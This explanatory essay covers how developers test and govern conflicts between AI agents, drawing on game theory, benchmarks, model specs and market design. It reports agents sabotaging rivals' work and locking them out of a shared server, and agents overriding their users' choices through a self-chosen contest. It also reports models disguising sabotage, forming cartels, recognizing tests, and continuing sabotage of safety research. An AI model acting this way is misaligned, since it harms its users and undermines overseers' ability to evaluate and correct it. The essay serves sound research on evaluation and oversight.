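If peaceful and mistaken opponents are equally common, always yielding is best as long as fewer than about 7% of opponents are exploiters. Never yielding is best only if more than about 84% are exploiters. The truce rate can't distinguish the agent that always yields from the one that yields conditionally, because both make peace with the same opponents.

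An agent's own score also leaves out the other side's losses. Peace would have brought the two sides a combined 60 points. When the agent that never yields meets a mistaken opponent, their combined score falls 40 points short of that, compared with only 3 points for the conditional agent and its opponent.

The mix of opponents can also change in response to the agent. A peaceful opponent scores 30 against the agent that always yields, but could score 50 by attacking it every time. Attacking the conditional agent every time would lower the opponent's score from 30 to 22. A developer who tested the always-yielding agent only against current opponents would therefore overestimate how well it would do once they learned that it always yields.

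### The case against toy games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to score, but an agent that plays it well may still behave badly in a real dispute. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, associate director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues against relying on such games to test language models because they are too simple to be a good guide to complicated settings. She adds that in more complicated games, researchers can't easily tell whether an agent failed because it was uncooperative or because it reasoned badly.

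Well-known games also appear in models' training text. In Chupilkin's games with a known length, many agents wrote out a textbook argument for attacking immediately. An agent that has memorized such an argument might not apply it to a dispute over a database.

Tilli adds that the wording of a game can change a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. A developer could check for this by presenting the same payoffs as a trade dispute, a dispute over a shared server and a border crisis. If the agent makes peace in 90% of the server disputes but only 40% of the border crises, neither figure is a good estimate of its general willingness to make peace.

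Another objection, which Tilli bases partly on research from 2024, is that an agent may seem cooperative because it isn't competent enough to pursue its own goal. This objection is less convincing for the strongest models of 2026, which have organized cartels and disguised their sabotage, but it still matters for experiments with small models. A simulation's rules can also make agents look more aggressive than they are, as may have happened in Payne's nuclear simulation.

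Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checked Opus 5 for this before its release, and Anthropic published the results. In runs where the model started with a clean record, it mentioned the possibility of a test 9.8% of the time. But when the institute showed it real records of its use paired with imitations, it told them apart 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. So a model may be able to recognize a test even if it doesn't mention one.

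Anthropic found further evidence by translating the internal activity of an early version of Opus 5 into short descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, the instructions didn't mention grading. The descriptions referred to a grader who might be lenient, but the model's written reasoning didn't. An agent that suspects its conduct is being graded has an obvious reason to apologize and propose a truce.

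Developers can make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real events. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model sometimes continues real internal sessions in which a model behaved recklessly. Anthropic could do the same with the fight between Mythos 5 agents that accidentally shared a directory.

### Testing one property at a time

Tilli proposes testing agents for the properties that make them cooperative or uncooperative, instead of judging them by how they play a whole game. Researchers would first study how a property affects the way agents interact, then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. For example, Piatti and colleagues found that agents managed shared resources better when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

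Tilli lists 27 properties, and several bear directly on leaving a conflict. These include whether the agent assumes that a stranger is hostile, whether it would accept a loss to keep a rival behind, and whether it keeps a promise when it would gain by breaking it. Researchers can test each property in many unrelated situations, which helps them separate it from the effects of wording. An agent is also less likely to suspect a test if the situation is ordinary, such as an unexplained deletion in a shared folder, than if it is asked to run a nuclear-armed state.

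Tilli distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent might be able to negotiate a truce but usually attack first. Developers need to know whether an agent can't negotiate or can but usually doesn't, because the two problems need different training.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) measures how readily a model passes a decision to someone else instead of acting alone. The paper calls this "escalation", though in a fight between agents it could be a way to de-escalate. The models' thresholds for doing this were hard to predict. Two Qwen3.5 models of different sizes differed by 25 percentage points, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38. Fine-tuning brought models close to the best possible decisions, and the improvement carried over to new subjects and costs. However, all the tasks were predictions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than a dispute with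 a rival.

Anthropic has tested how well models work out whom to trust. An agent had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

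A high score for suspicion isn't always good, though. In Anthropic's experiment on group decisions, agents often did badly because they gave too little weight to a colleague who disagreed with everyone else. Making them more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make this problem worse. In a conflict, a very suspicious agent might see through a false offer of peace but also reject a sincere apology.

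Testing properties separately has this weakness because their effects depend on one another. Tilli also acknowledges that results could become obsolete if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one. She therefore thinks simulated conflicts will still be useful for checking whether agents with certain properties behave as researchers predicted.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

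The largest of these simulations was a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams designed agents for social situations the teams could not see in advance. Concordia is a program in which a language model acts as game master, deciding what happens when agents describe their actions in words. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed on the code around it, such as an agent's memory and the steps the agent followed.

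Agents faced five types of situation. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between two villages, decided whether to join a strike, and played games such as Chicken on a reality show. Teams practised on public versions, and the organizers then tested the teams' agents on 14 hidden versions with new times, places and partners.

In some runs, most of the characters were copies of the agent under test and a few were outsiders. These runs tested whether the agent's way of cooperating was stable and whether selfish outsiders could undermine it. In other runs, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the other characters' habits. A truce rate from games between identical copies, like those on Anthropic's server, doesn't measure how an agent does in either situation.

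The organizers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was about 0.43. Only five agents did clearly better than a standard "rational" agent used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the standard one in their skill at persuasion, and the worst were especially bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

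The strike scenario helps identify agents that always make peace. The workers gain if enough of them stay on strike, so cooperating with colleagues means continuing a dispute with the employer. An agent that went back to work to avoid trouble would let the other strikers down.

Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless output, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method of testing on hidden scenarios is still more useful than the scores. Several teams told the organizers that their agents had done much better in practice runs than on the hidden scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents had become too specialized. A developer who trained and tested an agent on the same server dispute would not discover this overspecialization.

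### What other benchmarks measure

Paliskara and colleagues have released three of their four shared-resource settings as a benchmark, MAMUBench. It compares a group of agents, each serving its own user, with a single agent that serves everyone. This comparison reveals teams that avoid conflict but waste the budget, as the Opus 5 teams did.

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between AI agents and people in 150 multi-turn scenarios. When the researchers increased the pressure on an agent after it had made a good decision, it often reversed that decision. Tests of truces could also increase the pressure after the agents agree. A test that stops as soon as two agents agree will count a truce like the one in Vending-Bench Arena, which lasted less than a day, as a success.

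A model may also recognize a conflict without doing anything about it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gives a single agent contradictory instructions and separately records whether it points out the contradiction and what it does next. An agent that writes "we seem to have conflicting orders" and keeps deleting its rival's files should get credit for recognizing the conflict but not for leaving it.

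The multi-agent tests in the Opus 5 system card measure only teamwork, since no agent stood to gain from another's failure. Ten copies of the model answered 93.6% of a set of difficult web-search questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Teams of five also rebuilt computer programs faster than one agent could.

Anthropic also ran about 3,200 sessions in which an investigator model probed Opus 5 for bad behaviour. Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the findings and recommended acknowledging that the audit covered few multi-agent settings. Anthropic said it planned to add more, but in its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it still described the coverage as "relatively thin". Opus 5's good results in the audit are therefore weak evidence about how it treats rivals.

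### A test for leaving fights

A better test could start with two ordinary jobs. One agent has to cut a company's storage bill by morning, and another has to keep all customer records available for an inspection. Neither knows about the other, and the easiest way to cut the bill is to delete old records. The researchers know that moving the records to a cheap archive would mostly satisfy both principals, but the agents have to discover this.

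Fighting must use up something both sides need. Suppose an agent that gets its way completely earns 10 points for its principal, the other earns 0, and the archive earns 8 for each. Every exchange of deletions and restorations uses up computing time worth 1 point to each side. If the fight lasts more than two exchanges, even the winner would have done better with the archive. An agent that wins at once still gets more than 8, so the test also shows whether an agent will take a quick win that leaves its colleague with nothing.

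Some runs should begin in the middle of the fight, with 5 or 20 exchanges already on record. In half of these, the record should show that the agent under test struck first. The UK AI Security Institute used a similar method when it gave Claude models records in which they had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 13.6% of runs, and Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce on the shared server, so a model that usually makes peace may still continue harmful work already under way.

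The partners should include a copy of the agent, models from other companies, and scripted opponents that are peaceful, mistaken or exploitative. They should also include a model trained specifically to beat the agent, as in Piche and colleagues' experiment. The developer should keep some partners and some types of dispute out of training.

The test also needs cases where the agent shouldn't make peace. In one, the rival is about to give up. In another, two programs are overwriting each other's edits for good reasons, as Wikipedia's bots often did. In a third, a competitor offers to end a price war by fixing prices.

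Detecting rare failures requires many test runs. If an agent does something disastrous in 1% of disputes, there is a 30% chance that it will do nothing disastrous in 120 runs. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer who wants this assurance for each kind of opponent needs 300 runs against each.

The developer can then test a trained and an untrained copy of the same model on the same disputes. It should report all six measures separately for each kind of opponent, because an overall score would depend on a guess about how many opponents are exploiters.

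## Who should decide that a conflict ends?

In several of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 agents ended their fight over the server by holding a performance contest and agreeing to keep whichever version of the backend ran best. In one run, the agent installing Rust proposed the contest. It expected to win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". Rust won, and the agents installing Go and TypeScript handed over the code and dropped their users' instructions.

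Nobody had asked those users whether performance was their priority. A user might want Go because the whole team already knows it, even if Rust is faster. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog essay on the experiment, argues that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents took over their users' right to judge whether the job was done. Still, any settlement would have disappointed at least two of the three users, though it is less clear that the agents had the authority to choose which two.

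### What an agent may give up

An agent could simply obey its principal. Neither loser could then have conceded, and the fight would have continued until one side won by force or time ran out. Obedience makes an agent predictable and hard to bully. But a user who asks for a Go backend probably doesn't want four hours of sabotage. In Anthropic's example, an agent told to buy new shoes should understand that its user also cares about size and price.

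Principals could instead let their agents settle within set limits, just as insurers let claims adjusters pay up to a certain sum. Lawyers usually have less freedom. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to accept a settlement.

In the earlier dispute over stored records, each principal valued getting its way completely at 10 and the cheap archive at 8. If both principals have authorized any deal worth at least 7 to them, the agents can choose the archive without asking. Each limit should stay private. Otherwise, the other side could offer a deal worth only 7 and refuse to improve it.

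Limits also have to stay up to date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000. During the negotiation, somebody corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The report recommends that agents confirm the terms before committing, and that marketplaces give principals time to cancel.

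When the limits the principal set don't cover a dispute, the agent can stop and ask a human. Whether it should depends on how sure it is of the answer. Suppose a wrong concession would lose the principal 20 units of value and waiting for a reply would lose 3. An agent that is 80% sure its principal would accept should ask, because conceding without asking loses 4 units on average. At 90%, conceding loses only 2 units on average, so the agent should concede without asking.

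Asking works only if the agent reaches the right person. Each of the three users on the server would probably have repeated the original instruction, and only someone with authority over all three could have chosen a language. A rival may also lock the agent out while it waits for an answer, unless the system freezes the backend until the answer arrives. And if agents ask too often, people will start approving requests without reading them.

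The three approaches can work together. An agent could settle minor disputes within its limits but ask permission before giving up its whole task. It would stop attacking while it waited for an answer. The contest on the server would then have produced a recommendation for a manager instead of a final decision.

### Would the principal endorse the conflict?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call a conflict unendorsed if it results from a series of decisions that none of the agents' principals would approve after careful reflection. The server fight almost certainly qualifies, since all three users lost working time and none stood to gain from the sabotage.

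A principal can endorse even a mutually destructive conflict. In the earlier bargaining example, A did better on average by making a demand that risked war than by making a safe one, so its principal could approve the risky demand after careful thought.

Training an agent to leave conflicts its principal doesn't endorse gives the principal what they wanted anyway, but training it to leave conflicts the principal does endorse works against the principal, who may switch to a more aggressive model. Clifton and colleagues don't expect technical changes to agents to solve the problem of people who order unjustified conflicts. Laws and platform rules can restrain those people, as competition law restrains price-fixers.

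An agent that tries to do what its principal wants could still get into a conflict its principal does not endorse. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), this can happen only if the agent either lacks an ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstands what its principal wants in a dispute, and consulting the principal also fails to prevent the conflict.

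Consulting people can fail because the agent has already made a commitment it can't reverse, or because a disaster has left them unable to intervene. The agent may also have misled the people it consults. For example, an agent that mistakes a colleague for a saboteur could tell its user that somebody is destroying its work and ask permission to retaliate. The user might agree only because the report was wrong.

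Developers can't observe what a principal would endorse after reflection, and Clifton and colleagues admit that their definition is vague. The safest training examples are therefore the obvious ones, such as two employees' agents deleting each other's files all night. Training an agent to give up a hard negotiation is much riskier, because its principal may have wanted it to hold out.

### What developers tell their models

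Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it is written primarily for Claude. It puts safety first, which includes not undermining human oversight.

Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It should normally treat the agents it works with as colleagues, showing good faith but some caution, and it doesn't have to follow instructions from agents that aren't its principals. During long jobs, it should avoid unnecessary waiting, for example by doing other work after asking a question. But it should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile.

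An agent that followed this guidance would have stopped to ask before locking anyone out of the server. But written guidance doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 four months after publishing the constitution, and Opus 4.8 agents still disguised programs that attacked their rivals' work.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) centers on a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. The model should obey developers and users except for certain categories of harmful request. Text that arrives through tools or files has no authority by default, so a note from a rival agent in a shared folder is information rather than an order. The October 2025 version also has the model work within an agreed scope, which can specify the side effects it may cause and when it should check with somebody. In *Our approach to the Model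 Spec*, OpenAI explains that the chain of command also covers instructions that leave details for an agent to fill in.

A chain of command resolves conflicts between instructions given to the same model. On the server, each agent had instructions from only one user, and no agent's own instructions conflicted, so all three could have followed the chain of command perfectly and still fought. Developers could address this by explaining what an agent should do when another agent has legitimate but incompatible orders. Both companies' existing guidance suggests pausing, explaining the clash to the principals and leaving the other agent's work alone until somebody decides.

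### Changing the system instead

Some people would rather change the system around the agents than the agents themselves. The blog essay on the truce recommends limits on resource use, outside rules for when agents must stop, narrower permissions, and an independent check that the user got what they wanted. The agents must not be able to rewrite any of these.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the worst of the server fight, because an agent without control of the machine can't disable the other agents' accounts. But if all three agents could still install a backend, they could have kept replacing one another's versions. A lock prevents that by giving one program sole use of a resource until the program releases it.

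Locks can cause a different problem, deadlock. If A holds the database and needs the server, while B holds the server and needs the database, both wait forever. Programmers avoid this by making every program take its locks in the same order, or by letting locks expire. Even a well-designed lock would have given the backend to whichever agent arrived first, and arrival order is a poor basis for choosing a programming language.

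A coordinator with real authority could have chosen one language before the work began. Calling an agent the coordinator may achieve little if it lacks that authority. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and in some runs it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent. The games were bad with or without a chief executive. The blog essay argues that the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control a budget. The quality of the games is weak evidence that a title alone achieves little, because Anthropic also found that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

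Strict ownership of files would prevent many fights, but also much of the collaboration that makes a team useful. In the same experiment, with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but resolved few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and a lot of shared code.

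### Ending a race for speed

A rule change can also end a race between competitors who don't want to cooperate. On most stock exchanges, a computer handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, traders who have offered to sell at the old price rush to cancel their offers, and others rush to buy before they can. The fastest trader takes the whole profit, so each firm has reason to buy more speed whatever its rivals do.

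Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. In 2005, a typical opportunity to profit from a gap between their prices lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, although the profit from each opportunity had hardly changed. One company had spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

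Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose one firm is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another. Its speed helps only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise, both orders arrive in time and the better price wins. No firm has to trust its rivals to stop racing, because a firm that keeps racing gains very little.

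Most stock exchanges still process orders continuously, so trading firms race to have their orders processed first. In 2022, Matteo Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from London data and estimated that these races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Exchanges could end the races, but they earn money by selling fast connections, so they have a reason to let the races continue.

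### Bidding wars on a blockchain

Trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, once got into bidding wars much like the dollar auction. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, grouped into blocks. Miners, the operators who added blocks, usually gave priority to transactions with higher fees. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documents programs that competed for the same profitable trade by repeatedly raising their fees. The losing transaction often went into the block anyway, so its owner paid a fee for a failed trade. Failed transactions also took up space that other users could have used.

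In January 2021, the research group Flashbots gave traders a private channel for sending sealed bids to miners. Losing bids stayed out of the block and cost nothing, and much of the bidding soon moved there. Miners had good reason to adopt the channel because they received the winning bids, whereas a stock exchange that adopts batch auctions may lose income. After Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, specialist companies competed in a similar auction to assemble whole blocks.

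The redesign reduced the waste from public bidding wars but didn't protect other users. A program can still make someone pay more by buying just before their purchase and selling just after it. By 2024, a few companies were assembling most of the blocks, so the new system had also concentrated power. Designers who want to protect outsiders have to make that a separate goal, because contestants can spend less on fighting each other and still harm everyone else.

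### Bargaining under a fixed procedure

The owner of a system can also let agents bargain but decide in advance how the bargaining will end. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated power grid with two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At an hour when electricity was expensive, one agent's goal was to save money by running the diesel generators and draining the batteries. The other's goal was to prepare for emergencies by saving the fuel and charging the batteries.

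The agents settled their differences by talking directly, using a mediator agent, or applying a fixed formula that repeatedly averaged their proposals. The formula gave more weight to an agent that moved closer to the current compromise. Suppose A opens at 0 and B at 20, so the first compromise is 10. If A then moves to 5 and B only to 18, a plain average would rise to 11.5, leaving A worse off for conceding more.

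The formula instead divides each agent's original distance from the compromise by its new distance. This gives A a weight of 10/5 = 2 and B a weight of 10/8 = 1.25, so the weighted average stays at 10. In this simple case, A can concede more than B without being exploited.

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method. A score of 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 the worst:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
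|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the simple midpoint on average. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The averages fit the loss of efficiency but don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the agents was 0.07 with direct talks, 0.07 with the formula and 0.12 with the mediator. But unfair deals that favour different sides in different trials can cancel out in the averages.

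In one trial, the agents used all ten rounds allowed under the formula because the resilience agent had almost stopped making concessions. The system then imposed the last weighted average. This procedure guarantees that the dispute ends, whether or not the agents consent. A grid operator can reasonably demand that of programs that control its own equipment. The study covered only one hour of one simulated day, so its scores may not apply elsewhere.

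### When nobody is in charge

Rules like these need somebody who can impose them. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three groups according to who governs them:

| Setting | Who can impose an end to a conflict | Available measures |
|---|---|---|
| One organization governs every agent | That organization | Narrow permissions, priorities, shutting an agent down |
| Several organizations share agreed rules | The platform, or whoever the agreement names | Quotas, automatic pauses, cancellation periods, arbitration |
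| Agents meet in an open environment | Nobody with authority over all of them | Restricting one's own agent, voluntary standards |

Within one organization, rules should be enough to prevent most destructive fights, if somebody notices the conflicting instructions. Training is still useful as a backup because managers won't anticipate every clash.

According to the report, voluntary restraint is unreliable when several organizations share a platform. If one company trains its agents to use less of a shared resource, competitors' agents can take more. A quota for everyone prevents this. The platform may also need to require monitoring for collusion, since sellers who profit from a cartel have little reason to look for one among their own agents.

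A company can easily misjudge which setting it is in. It might build a customer service agent to talk to people, and then customers might start sending their own agents. The company may have no way to contact whoever is responsible for some of those agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations assume any unfamiliar agent in an open environment may be hostile. An organization can restrict what its own agent is able to do, or join voluntary systems that verify agents' identities and record their conduct. Reid and colleagues describe these systems as largely immature, and agents can manipulate them, for example by inflating one another's reputations.

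This advice could make conflict more likely if agents respond to suspicion by attacking, as they did on the server. But an agent can distrust a stranger without retaliating. It can refuse the stranger's files, risk only a small amount on the first deal and walk away from a threat. When agents meet without a common authority, that restraint has to come from the limits their principals set and the habits they learned in training.
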